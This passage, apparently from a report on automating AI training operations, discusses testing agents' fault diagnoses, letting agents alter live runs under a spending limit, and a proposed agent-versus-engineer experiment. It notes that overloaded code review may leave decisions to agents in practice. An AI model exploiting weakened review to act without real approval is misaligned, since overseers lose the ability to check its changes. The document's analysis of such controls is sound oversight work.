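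A record of an agent's diagnoses of consecutive incidents would be much more informative than selected successes. A lab could save the agent's diagnosis of each new fault before its engineers reached theirs, and publish all the results. If the agent got 24 of 30 right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate would be about 63 to 90 percent. At Llama 3's rate of manual interventions, one run would take about a year and a half to produce 30 cases, but a lab with several large runs could collect them sooner. A high score on faults that involve many nodes would be good evidence that agents are ready to lead most diagnoses.

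### Changing a live run

This will probably be the last of the four to be automated. Simple monitors already restart runs by fixed rules, as K2-Horizon's did. But no public evidence shows that an agent can reliably decide when to change the learning rate, drop some of the data or roll the run back thousands of steps. The team never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently, so even a lab with complete records has few clear examples to train an agent on.

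Labs can let an agent make some of these decisions by setting a spending limit. With a limit of $5,000, an agent could have ordered the $4,600 rollback in the K2-Horizon example by itself, but it would have had to wake an engineer before going back 2,000 steps at a cost of $21,000. The team could raise the limit as the agent's record improved. The limit controls only the immediate cost, though, and a change to the learning rate that costs little at first can still do expensive damage later.

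Labs may also hand the decision to agents before they have good evidence that agents make it well. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. A team that has to approve dozens of proposed changes a day may stop examining each one carefully, which would effectively leave the decisions to the agent.

A lab could gather better evidence for about $250,000. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens takes about 4,100 H100-hours at 40 percent utilization, or roughly $12,000 at $3 an hour. The lab could start 20 such runs with settings that make them unstable, have agents manage ten and engineers manage the other ten, and compare the final loss on held-out text and the GPU-hours used. If the agents did as well as the engineers, that would be a good reason to expect this part of the job to be automated sooner. The test would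 still miss failures that occur only in much larger runs. To cover those, a lab would have to record an agent's recommendations during a frontier run while people made the decisions.
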